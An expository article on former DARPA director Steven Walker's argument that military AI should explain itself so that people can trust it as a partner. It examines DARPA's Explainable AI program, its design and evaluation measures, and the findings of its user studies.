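# Steven H. Walker on explainable AI and machines as trusted partners

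## What Walker said about explanation, trust and partnership

Steven H. Walker, who led the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA from 2017 to January 2020, argued that military artificial intelligence (AI) must be able to explain its answers. He held that explanations would let service members trust a machine and work with it as a partner instead of using it as a tool.

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, funds high-risk research for the US armed forces, mostly at companies and universities. The government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite. Walker (2018), in *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request*, counted about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who oversaw about 250 programs. The Hertz Foundation, a US science charity, put the yearly budget in Walker's time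 at roughly $3.5 billion. Program managers stay for three to five years and bring most of the ideas, so a DARPA director chooses and defends programs more than he invents them. Walker kept citing a research program on explanation that he did not originate. DARPA conceived it before he took charge, and it ended after he left.

Walker came to the subject as an aerospace engineer, with a doctorate in the field from the University of Notre Dame, according to the Defense Science Board's *Steven H. Walker* (2024), an official biography. He told C4ISRNET (2019), a defense technology news site, that his background was in hypersonics, which concerns flight at more than five times the speed of sound. Sandra Erwin, a reporter at SpaceNews, writes that he was deputy director of DARPA from October 2012 to December 2016, acting director from January to October 2017, and director from November 2017 until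 10 January 2020. Three days later he joined the arms maker Lockheed Martin as chief technology officer. Lockheed Martin (2025) appointed Craig Martell to that post, effective 23 June 2025.

Walker told reporters on 1 March 2018 that he and his colleagues divided the history of AI into three waves (Defense Writers Group, 2018). In the first, people write rules and the program applies them, as tax software does. In the second, engineers give a program large sets of examples and it finds statistical patterns in them. Most second-wave systems are neural networks, layered mathematical models that can recognize images or play the board game Go better than people. DARPA hoped to build third-wave systems, which would understand the context they work in, adapt when it changes and explain themselves. Walker said that existing systems "fail miserably" at adapting to change.

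### Walker's statements from 2017 to 2019

*Defense Innovation and Research* (Walker, 2017), a written statement to a Senate subcommittee dated 3 May 2017, includes a passage headed "Getting Smart Machines to Tell Not Just What, But Why." In it, Walker wrote that machine learning would soon produce systems that act largely on their own but could not explain their "sometimes surprising or even flat-out counterproductive decisions." This made the systems less useful and hindered the people who had to program corrections. He wrote that DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, would help users "understand, effectively manage, and appropriately trust" a new generation of artificial partners. Trust is appropriate when it matches how reliable the machine is in the case at hand, so that the user accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones.

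The next month, at a cyber-defense conference in Baltimore, he spoke more loosely. "A lot of AI today is a black box," he said, meaning that people can see a system's inputs and outputs but can't follow how it gets from one to the other. He said a neural network's answer is right 90 percent of the time, but in the last 10 percent "sometimes it really screws up." He gave the figure as a rule of thumb, without citing a measurement. According to C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine*, he wanted psychologists and others to find out what would make a person comfortable working with a machine, and what that person must know about how it reaches an answer.

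His predecessor, Arati Prabhakar, had illustrated the same problem a year earlier with a picture of a baby holding a toothbrush, which an image-recognition system had labeled a baseball bat. She said such systems beat people on average but make mistakes that no person would, and she urged caution about where and how to use them. Walker's solution was to have the machine show its method along with its answer.

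In the March 2018 session, Walker told the reporters that learning systems were also "very brittle." They tend to fail when the data change, and "it doesn't take a lot to trick an AI system." He connected this weakness with explanation, which he said would matter "if you want a warfighter to sit there and trust the machine." The ability to explain itself does not make a system harder to fool, although a good explanation might show the user that something has fooled it. Walker had other programs working to make the systems themselves more robust.

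Two weeks later he testified before a House subcommittee. His written statement placed the XAI program at the center of DARPA's push toward third-wave AI. The new systems were to explain their reasoning, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. To predict that behavior, a user would need more than the reason for one answer; they would need a mental model of how the machine works and when it will succeed or fail. In his spoken answer, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *A Review and Assessment of the Fiscal Year 2019 Budget Request* (2019), Walker contrasted the XAI program with a machine "spitting out an answer with a probability of correctness." He wanted the machine to show how and why it reached its answer.

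On 7 September 2018, at DARPA's sixtieth-anniversary symposium, Walker announced AI Next, a campaign to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving." He said that machines could not reason in context and that no training could cover every eventuality. DARPA (2018) described the campaign as more than $2 billion for "new and existing programs" and listed explainability as one of many topics, alongside robustness, security, efficiency and common sense. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Walker also promised work on the inner workings of existing systems, partly so that engineers could guarantee their performance in military and safety-critical use.

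Walker met reporters again on 1 May 2019, in a session transcribed by the Defense Writers Group (2019). This time he defined the third wave in terms of partnership: "Humans don't just use machines as tools but actually as partners." He called this "still very foundational work." He said such a partnership would let service members do all sorts of things more effectively in war, but he gave no example.

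### Highnam and the debt to Licklider

When a reporter at that session asked how AI Next was going, Walker passed the question to his deputy, Peter Highnam, whom he had credited with leading the campaign. Highnam summed up the three waves as "Describe, Recognize and Explain." A third-wave system would give an answer that fits what the user wants to do at that moment, and it would help the user establish trust in it.

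Highnam traced the idea to J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who helped found interactive computing. In 1960, when computers were room-sized machines used for tasks such as calculating trajectories, Licklider proposed making the computer a partner. "And partnership means trust," Highnam said. Walker had cited Licklider's paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis," to the House subcommittee a year before Highnam's remarks. Walker and Highnam both treated the paper as DARPA's own work, although Licklider published it two years before he joined the agency.

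Highnam (2019) gave explanation a smaller role than Walker did in making a machine a partner. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, he looked forward to machines that function "more as colleagues than as tools." Explanation would help users understand the systems and know how much to trust them in various situations, but the "real breakthrough" would be common sense. Without it, AI systems would remain powerful but limited tools, which implies that a machine could explain every answer faithfully and still be a tool. A partner in a war zone must know when to speak and what to say, he wrote, and for that it needs a good idea of what each person already knows. Soldiers under stress would soon switch off a machine that interrupted them to state the obvious.

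### The limits he set

Walker did not want machines to take over the decision to kill. In March 2018 he distinguished "autonomy at rest," software that helps people decide faster, from "autonomy in motion," such as robots and unmanned vehicles. He saw good uses for both. But he said the Pentagon had "a pretty clear DoD policy" that "we're not going to put a machine in charge of making that decision," and he agreed with it. He did not think the United States would ever do otherwise. In its news report on the session, the Department of Defense restated this expectation as a flat assertion that the country will not allow machines to make that decision. In May 2019 Walker repeated that a human should make the lethal decision, but left open whether that person had to be on board the weapon.

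Walker's account of the policy was stricter than its text. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which was in force with minor changes when he spoke, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also covered weapons that apply lethal force autonomously. In a notice reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Pentagon* (2012), the department defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. A person might therefore exercise the required judgment when switching the weapon on, and leave the choice of target to the machine. Walker's account matches the text only if switching the weapon on counts as making the lethal decision.

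Critics had read the directive this way from the start. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, saw in it a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons under guidelines. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, considered this a missed chance to clear up the ambiguity.

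The case for explanation is stronger when a person makes the final decision, because the outcome then depends on how well that person can judge what the machine proposes. The case is weaker for autonomy in motion. Walker told the Senate in 2017 that DARPA's unmanned ship Sea Hunter could cross thousands of kilometers of ocean with "only sparse supervisory oversight." For most of that voyage, nobody would be there to read an explanation and act on it.

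In March 2018 Walker also called the work on explanation "very nascent" basic research. The blog post *DARPA head on AI dangers* (pbokelly, 2018) quotes the Washington Post's report of an interview he gave to its columnist David Ignatius that December. Walker said that AI was "a very fragile capability" and that generalized AI, with abilities as broad as a person's, was "a long way off," even in the third wave. He said of AI's dangers, "It's not one of those things that keeps me up at night." He had told another audience that what did keep him up was the thought of a man-made pathogen to which people have no resistance, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Robots, exoskeletons, and invisible planes*. His case for explanation therefore rested on concern about ordinary errors that users could not foresee, rather than on a fear that machines would escape control.

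Walker held the same view at Lockheed Martin, though he now had a product to sell. In Breaking Defense's *Rapidly evolving threats demand 21st Century Security solutions* (2023), an interview Lockheed Martin paid for, he called it "critical" to explain to users why an AI system makes its decisions. He said humans should make the final decisions and again spoke of "human-machine partnership." He offered no evidence that explanations had helped anyone. In Lockheed Martin's *The defense sector is getting a speed boost from AI, experts say*, another paid piece, he discussed large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text. Lockheed Martin was studying how these models might interpret a battle for commanders. In this piece, Walker asked for accuracy but did not mention explanation.

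### The argument in steps

Walker never set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from his statements, it runs as follows:

1. Service members will not, or should not, rely on a machine that they cannot question.
2. An explanation lets them judge whether the machine's answer is right.
3. A machine whose answers stand up to this judgment earns their trust.
4. Trust makes it possible for person and machine to work as partners.

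The opening step claims both that people refuse to rely on unexplained answers and that they ought to refuse. An experimenter can test the first claim by counting how often people accept a machine's answer with and without an explanation. The second depends on values as well as evidence. Highnam himself supplied a counterexample when he compared trust in AI to a driver's trust in a car's brakes. Drivers cannot question their brakes, but they reasonably trust them because engineers have tested brakes and brakes have nearly always worked.

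Walker knew of this other way to establish trust. In Baltimore he described a second program, on how to verify a learning system before anyone trusts it. In May 2019 he said that verification is hard because testing an autonomous system in the usual way would take "almost an infinite number" of test points. His case for explanation is most persuasive when a machine will meet situations that no tester foresaw, and less persuasive for a narrow task with a long, well-documented record.

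The claim that explanations help people judge answers is the easiest to test. Researchers can give two groups the same answers from the same machine, add explanations for only one group, and see which group catches more of the errors. Since Walker thought a bare probability insufficient, a fair test would also include a group that sees each answer with its probability. If the machine is right in nine out of ten cases where it reports 90 percent, users already have some idea from the probability of when to be careful, and an explanation has to improve on that. It may not, because it may be wrong about what the model computed, or be accurate but meaningless to a soldier with ten seconds to decide.

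Experiments can also show whether good answers lead users to trust a system, provided that researchers measure the trust users report separately from their reliance, which is whether they accept or override the machine's answers. Someone may say they trust a system greatly but constantly overrule it, or distrust it but accept its answers because time is short.

Partnership is harder to test because Walker never defined it. He probably meant at least that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone, which researchers can measure, but a good tool can meet that standard too. If a partner also needs common sense, as Highnam thought, then trust is at most one of the conditions, and the last step of the argument does not follow from the others.

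### Comfort and appropriate trust

Walker's statements don't make clear what kind of trust he wanted. In Baltimore he talked about what would make a person comfortable with a machine, but before Congress he talked about appropriate trust. The difference matters because an explanation that sounds convincing can make a user comfortable with a wrong answer. "Appropriate trust", the more careful phrase, may have been the agency's rather than his own, since Highnam used almost the same sentence about the XAI program in his Senate statement a year later.

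Suppose that a machine answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, the rate Walker mentioned, and that a user deciding alone is right 70 percent of the time. The user can accept each of the machine's answers or reject it and decide alone.

| What the user does | Right answers accepted from the machine | Right answers reached alone | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 900 |
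| Rejects 60 of the 100 errors and 90 of the 900 right answers | 810 | 105 of 150 | 915 |
| Rejects 30 percent of both | 630 | 210 of 300 | 840 |

A user who is merely reassured by explanations accepts every answer and scores 900, the same as without explanations. A user who becomes suspicious but cannot tell good answers from bad scores lower. Explanations improve the result only when they help the user identify which answers to reject. On average, rejecting a wrong answer adds 0.7 of a correct answer and rejecting a right one loses 0.3, so overriding the machine raises the score only if more than 30 percent of the rejected answers are wrong. That share is 40 percent in the second row (60 out of 150) and 10 percent in the third, which is the machine's ordinary error rate.

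Even the discerning user gains only 15 correct answers in 1,000. If the user's trust were perfectly appropriate, so that they rejected all 100 errors and nothing else, the total would be 970. These sums assume that the user is equally good at every rejected case. Prabhakar's toothbrush example suggests otherwise, since anyone who looks at the picture can correct that mistake. If the user in the second row were right about 95 percent of the 60 rejected errors, the total would rise from 915 to 930. The sums also count every mistake equally. An officer deciding on a strike might reasonably accept a lower total if the machine mistook a farmer's rake for a rifle less often.

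## How DARPA's Explainable AI program was designed

DARPA began planning the XAI program in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers and weighing strategies before it called for proposals in August 2016. David Gunning, a program manager who had earlier run the DARPA project that led to Apple's Siri, created the program and managed it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over. In late 2016, DARPA listed Arati Prabhakar as its director and Walker as her deputy.

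### What a director decides

In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta write that a program manager usually collects ideas from the military and from researchers, develops them into a program with goals, a schedule and a budget, and then has to persuade the office director and finally the agency director. For Explainable AI, the office director was John Launchbury. DARPA wrote that his duties included developing new programs with his managers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), managers also select projects and end them if necessary, while the leadership sets priorities for the whole agency and balances its portfolio.

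Directors differ in how closely they follow this pattern. Cheney and Van Atta note that Anthony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, steered programs from above much more than most. DARPA had published the XAI program's design five months before Walker became acting director, so Prabhakar approved it, although Walker may have advised her. He was in charge when the research started in May 2017 and for most of its duration. His decisions on the program concerned priorities. He kept it when he could have cut it, defended it before Congress and gave explainability a place in AI Next.

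The program was also a small part of what Walker oversaw. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. At those rates, the eleven teams DARPA chose would have cost between $9 million and $22 million a year, less than 1 percent of the agency's budget.

### The user and the six questions

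DARPA designed the program for people who depend on an AI system in their work, rather than for the engineers who build it. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two such users. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of video, images and other data. The analyst must weed out false alarms, notice when the software's accuracy drifts, and judge whether an item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. An operator of an autonomous system, such as a drone, must decide which missions it can handle, including some that its designers never planned for.

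The operator was to get the explanation in a review after the mission, to help decide what to delegate next time. Walker had talked of a warfighter who has to "sit there and trust the machine," which suggests someone with far less time. But a review afterward suits a ship like Sea Hunter, which crosses an ocean with hardly anyone watching, because people ashore can study its decisions after the voyage.

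Gunning listed six questions that a user of current systems could not answer:

- Why did the system give this answer?
- Why did it not give a different one?
- In which cases does it work well?
- In which cases does it go wrong?
- When should the user trust it?
- How can the user put a mistake right?

Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update, illustrated the aim with a picture of a cat. The existing system labels it a cat with a probability of 0.93, the kind of unexplained answer Walker complained about. The future system adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and shows the user a telling feature. From the list of features, users can learn why the system answered "cat" but little about why it ruled out "dog," since dogs also have fur, whiskers and claws. Users also can't tell from the list when the system will fail.

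In his slides, Gunning paired the last question, "How do I correct an error?", with the reply "I know why you erred." This promised less than his other replies, because a user can know why a system went wrong without being able to fix it. DARPA conceded in its call for proposals that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

### Three technical routes

DARPA suggested three ways to build systems that could answer these questions, and let bidders combine them or propose something else.

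*Interpretable models* are models whose workings a person can read. DARPA's call gives the example of Bayesian rule lists, short series of if-then rules that an algorithm selects from data. An invented list for an analyst might be: if a truck visits the depot at night, flag it; otherwise, if it stays for more than an hour, flag it; otherwise, ignore it. The user reads down to the first rule that applies, and that rule is the reason for the answer. Because the rules are the model itself, the explanation always matches what the model computed. But another system must first identify things such as trucks and depots in the raw video, which is what neural networks do best.

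*Deep explanation* modifies or adds to a neural network so that it also produces reasons. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes how a team led by Raytheon BBN matched units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the network classifies a picture, the software identifies which of these units responded and uses their concepts to write a sentence such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars."

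Another technique trains a second network to write the explanation, much as networks write captions for photographs. In Gunning's example, the explanation for labeling a bird a downy woodpecker is that it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Even if that description is accurate, the first network might have relied on the tree bark in the background instead.

*Model induction* leaves the black box alone and studies it from outside. Researchers change the input, record how the answers change, and fit a simpler model to the results. Suppose that a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for containing a pedestrian. With the head covered, the score falls to 0.8; with only the legs covered, it falls to 0.3. A simple model that fits all three answers is

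score = 0.2 + 0.1 × head + 0.6 × legs

where "head" and "legs" equal 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is covered. The model attributes the detection mostly to the legs. It also predicts a score of 0.2 when both parts are covered. The network's real score might be 0.3, if the head makes a difference only when the legs are visible, and then the explanation is wrong for that case. *Improving Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that explanations by way of a stand-in model may be less faithful to the original.

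Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, ran such experiments on a pedestrian detector, systematically including and removing concepts to learn their effects. A team at Rutgers University explained a model's decisions by selecting examples from its training data. To explain why the model classified a face as angry, for instance, the team would show faces that it resembled and faces that it differed from.

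### The assumed trade-off

DARPA wanted several approaches because it assumed "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain. The easiest to explain, such as decision trees (which sort cases through a series of branching tests), were less accurate. Work on deep explanation aimed to make the accurate methods easier to understand, and work on interpretable models aimed to improve the accuracy of methods people could already understand. Future developers could then choose the balance their application needed.

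Gunning illustrated the tension with a chart that put neural networks at one end and decision trees at the other. He marked the explainability axis "notional," so the chart showed his expectations rather than measurements. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension.

Other researchers dispute it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterward. She included computer vision among the fields where this might work. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate interpretable model a false one. It reports that most methods are about equally accurate on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet.

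Evidence is mixed on whether explainable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than black-box models. It also reviews a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found a different drawback, much longer training times, in methods that explicitly seek the sparsest models. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still describes accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions, with simple models doing worst on complex tasks.

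Much of the evidence against the trade-off comes from studies of tabular data, while DARPA's teams worked mainly on images, video and simulated control. Assuming a trade-off was therefore more reasonable for the program's problems than in general. Even there, it did not always hold, since the program's managers reported in 2021 that training a system to explain itself could sometimes improve its performance.

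### Teams and schedule

Three of the eleven development teams worked on both data analysis and autonomous systems, three on autonomous systems alone and five on data analysis alone. Gunning wanted each team to include specialists in human-computer interaction as well as machine learning, so that they would develop together the model and the way it presented its explanations.

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA asked it to summarize existing theories and then build a computer model to predict which explanations would work. Looking back in 2021, Gunning, Turek and two colleagues called the computer model "a bridge too far." The team produced descriptive models instead and advised the developers on their experiments. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

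DARPA planned two phases. During the first 18 months, each team would demonstrate its technology on a problem of its own. Over the next 30 months, the evaluator would compare the systems, and the teams would finish by delivering software that others could build on. The first formal evaluation took place in the fall of 2018, and two more followed in the second phase.

### How to measure an explanation

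DARPA's call proposed five kinds of measure:

| Measure | What researchers try to find out |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Does the user find the explanation clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Does the user understand the system's decisions, strengths and weaknesses, and can they predict what it will do? |
| Task performance | Does the user make better decisions with the explanation? |
| Appropriate trust | Does the user know when to rely on the system and when not to? |
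| Correctability | Can the user identify and correct the system's errors? |

Gunning marked correctability as "extra credit." The psychology team, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, connected the other four measures in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They hypothesized that good, satisfying explanations give users a better mental model, which in turn leads to better performance and appropriate trust, but they cited earlier research in which the measures had diverged.

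People often overestimate how well they understand a complex system, so a satisfied user may have a poor mental model of it. In one experiment, people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. In another, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn in a paper on a study with 69 participants that even a prediction test can mislead.

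Trust is the hardest to score, because mistrust can be justified. If an explanation shows that a system has mistaken a shadow for a vehicle, the user should trust that answer less. A researcher who judged explanations by how much they raised trust would record this one as a failure. Hoffman and colleagues recommended measuring trust repeatedly during an experiment, because one surprising error can make a confident user doubt everything.

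The researchers also developed a questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations. To check it, they had eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The bad explanations were deliberately sparse and partly incorrect, which made the test easier than if they had been fluent, detailed and false.

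For the first round of experiments, the Naval Research Laboratory set out four conditions. Users would work with the new system without explanations, with partial explanations, or with full ones, and a control group would use a leading system that could not explain itself. Comparing the new system with and without explanations would isolate the effect of the explanations. Comparing the new system with the control system would show whether making it explainable had reduced its performance. The plan did not specifically require a group that saw each answer with its probability, although a team could have used the partial condition for that.

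Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, advised testing how well the person and the machine perform together, as well as each alone. The joint test comes closest to measuring the partnership Walker wanted, but it doesn't establish what level of performance is good enough. Hoffman and colleagues pointed out that a 90 percent success rate would be a miracle in spinal surgery but barely acceptable in routine wrist surgery. Such thresholds "come from policy," they wrote, so the Pentagon would have to set its own for each use.

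### From common problems to separate ones

In its call, DARPA planned to test all the systems in the second phase on common problems set by the evaluator. It wanted to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project," and Gunning hoped some of the problems might grow into an open international competition. His November 2017 update kept this plan and listed candidate problems, including the strategy game StarCraft II, a driving simulator and questions about images. By 2019, however, Gunning and Aha were describing problems that the developers and the evaluator chose together.

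Gunning, Turek and their colleagues later explained that it had quickly become clear that exploring many approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable. This was reasonable, because a method that explains moves in a strategy game may not help someone who searches photographs, and a shared test might have pushed the teams toward methods that scored well on it.

The change made it much harder to compare the teams' results. For example, one team's explanations might raise users' accuracy from 60 to 70 percent in a game, while another's might raise it from 80 to 85 percent on questions about images. Nobody could tell from these figures which technique was better, because the tasks, the users and the room for improvement all differ. Each team could also choose a problem that suited its method. Without shared tasks, DARPA could not replace Gunning's notional chart with a measured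 one, although the program was supposed to give developers a range of options along the trade-off it illustrated.

For the final year, the evaluation team under Eric Vorm developed a scoring system that rated the design of each user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. A high score meant that a team had run a sound experiment, not that its explanations had helped more than another team's. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) presents the psychology team's own scorecard, which rates the support a system gives users in explaining it to themselves and was offered partly as a way to compare approaches. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) reports on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, where researchers were still trying to design experiments that different groups could reuse.

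## What the program's experiments with users found

About 12,700 people took part in the XAI program's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide presentation by Turek, the program manager. Researchers guided 1,900 participants through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for pay. The AI systems date from about 2018 to 2021, and in the studies described here they mostly classified images or played games.

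Turek listed these lessons:

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of reading them can lower performance.
- Advisability, a system's ability to take advice from a user and change its behavior accordingly, raises trust significantly more than explanations alone.

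The third lesson is the most encouraging for Walker's case, because users need to reject wrong answers. Turek gave no effect sizes with the list. The individual studies show how much each lesson depends on the task.

### Oregon State's strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested explanations on 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied AI. The participants watched an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, control a tank on a map with four quadrants. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to choose one quadrant to attack. It had learned from 30,000 practice games to earn points by damaging enemies and to avoid losing points for damage to itself and its friends.

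One group saw saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of an input that most influenced the agent. A second group saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Reward bars split the score the agent expects from an action into its sources:

expected score = sum of the expected scores for each type of reward

Suppose the agent expects +120 for destroying an enemy fort in one quadrant and −30 for damage to friendly forts, a total of 90. In another quadrant it expects +70 and −5, a total of 65. It attacks the first quadrant, and the bars show that it accepted more damage to friendly forts for a larger gain.

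At the end of the two-hour session, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. The two kinds of explanation also helped people notice different things. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent overestimated the penalties for hitting friends. Most of those who noticed that the agent changed its behavior when it was close to death had seen saliency maps.

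Participants also predicted each move before they saw it, and no group did better than the others overall. At four decision points, at least 75 percent of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could do little to help. Where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than random guessing. At three other points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People without explanations could use a simple rule, such as expecting an attack on the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

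A person can therefore get better at describing a system without getting better at predicting what it will do. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) also found that redesigned explanations improved 69 participants' mental models but not their predictions. Prediction is more useful than description to an operator who must decide which missions to give a drone.

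The Oregon State team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no model of its own world. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a second agent, which played a game based on StarCraft II and searched ahead through possible futures. In a study with 22 people, the 11 who saw its search tree made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw explanations without the look-ahead.

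The researchers then noticed that participants also had to work out for themselves how to use the explanations. They borrowed the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. For each decision under review, the user writes down what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why, and records what they learned. In the final experiment, users looked for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the flaws, and a smaller share of their reports were false alarms.

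Both groups in that experiment had the same explanations, so the difference came from the procedure. The procedure suits the post-mission review that DARPA had planned, but not decisions that must be made in seconds.

### The Amidar agent

The team led by Charles River Analytics trained an agent that it could not explain at all. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team spent a week playing 1980s video games and chose Amidar. The player moves around a grid, earns points by covering each line segment for the first time, and avoids five enemies. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level. It seemed to dodge enemies, sometimes moving toward one and turning away at the last moment.

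They wanted to generate counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the machine to make another decision. For example, an explanation might be that the agent went west to avoid the enemy and would have kept going if the enemy hadn't been there. But the agent did not react consistently when they changed the situation. After debugging the explanation software at length, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

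In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player to other positions. The agent's score collapsed every time. In one example, filling in one line segment cut its reward by a factor of about ten, although the change left it closer to finishing the level. In the worst cases the agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment.

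The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it met in training. Druce and colleagues compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the play calls for it. If someone asks what the actor would have done in other circumstances, the answer is that "the script didn't cover any other situations."

This is a problem for the demand that any machine explain itself. A reason for one decision implies something about other decisions. For example, if the agent turned west because of the enemy, it should behave differently when the enemy is gone. No such statement was true of this agent. People could still inspect its full calculation, but nobody could shorten it into an accurate account in terms of enemies and paths.

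Requiring explanations anyway would invite false ones. People who watched the agent already wrongly credited it with clever tactics, and a saliency map that highlighted a nearby enemy could have reinforced that belief. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that researchers' explanations based on saliency maps of game-playing agents are often subjective and impossible to disprove. They recommended using the maps to explore ideas about an agent rather than to explain it.

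A more useful requirement would be that an explanation pass a test in which someone changes the circumstances it cites and checks whether the machine's behavior changes as predicted. The Amidar agent would fail, which would be a good reason not to deploy it. Walker had complained that learning systems were brittle and could not explain themselves. In this agent the two faults had the same cause, and the remedy was better training. When Witty and colleagues began each practice game with 50 random moves, the agent scored almost twice as much in the altered games. The Charles River team found similar weaknesses in several other learning methods of the time, though some did much better after practice in thousands of varied environments.

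### Telling users when to trust an agent

Since reasons were unavailable, the team tried to show users how reliable the Amidar agent was. During play, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the gap between the score the agent predicted and the score it later earned. They plotted the distance between the current situation and the most similar one in its training, as the network represented them. The display also showed whether the agent would keep at least 75 percent of its usual score after certain changes to the board. The researchers could calculate the score gap only because they could run each game to its end, which a user in the field could not do.

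Eighteen people watched the agents, some with this display and some without. On a five-point scale, reported trust averaged 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without. The abstract calls the increase statistically significant, but the results section says it narrowly missed the usual threshold. Acceptance rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02. However, the acceptance questions asked whether the interface helped people understand the agent, so a higher score with explanations is unsurprising. With explanations, participants were barely better at predicting how the agents would perform.

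Charles River Analytics got a similar result in an experiment with 22 people using the pedestrian detector. Explanations raised people's trust in the system and their acceptance of it, but did not help them predict what it would do. If people trust a system more without getting better at predicting its behavior, their trust may be no more appropriate than before.

### A helper in StarCraft II

The company's last study was the program's clearest case of explanations improving teamwork. Players used two groups of five marines to defend a base against waves of three attackers. They could control both groups themselves or hand one to an AI helper. They scored up to 200 points for surviving marines and up to 100 for the condition of a supply depot.

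XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page from the program's software toolkit, describes the explanations. The team recorded several hundred games and trained a second model to predict the helper's actions from facts a player can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. This model was more than 99 percent accurate on data not used to train it. The software then searches for changes to those facts that would have changed the action. For example, it might find that the helper would have moved elsewhere if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

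Participants played alone, then with the helper, and finally with the helper after studying explanations of its past games. Their mental models and scores improved after the explanations. Since everyone saw the explanations last, practice could account for part of the gain, but Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Players learned when to leave the helper switched off, and some also learned to lure enemies away from places where it would fail.

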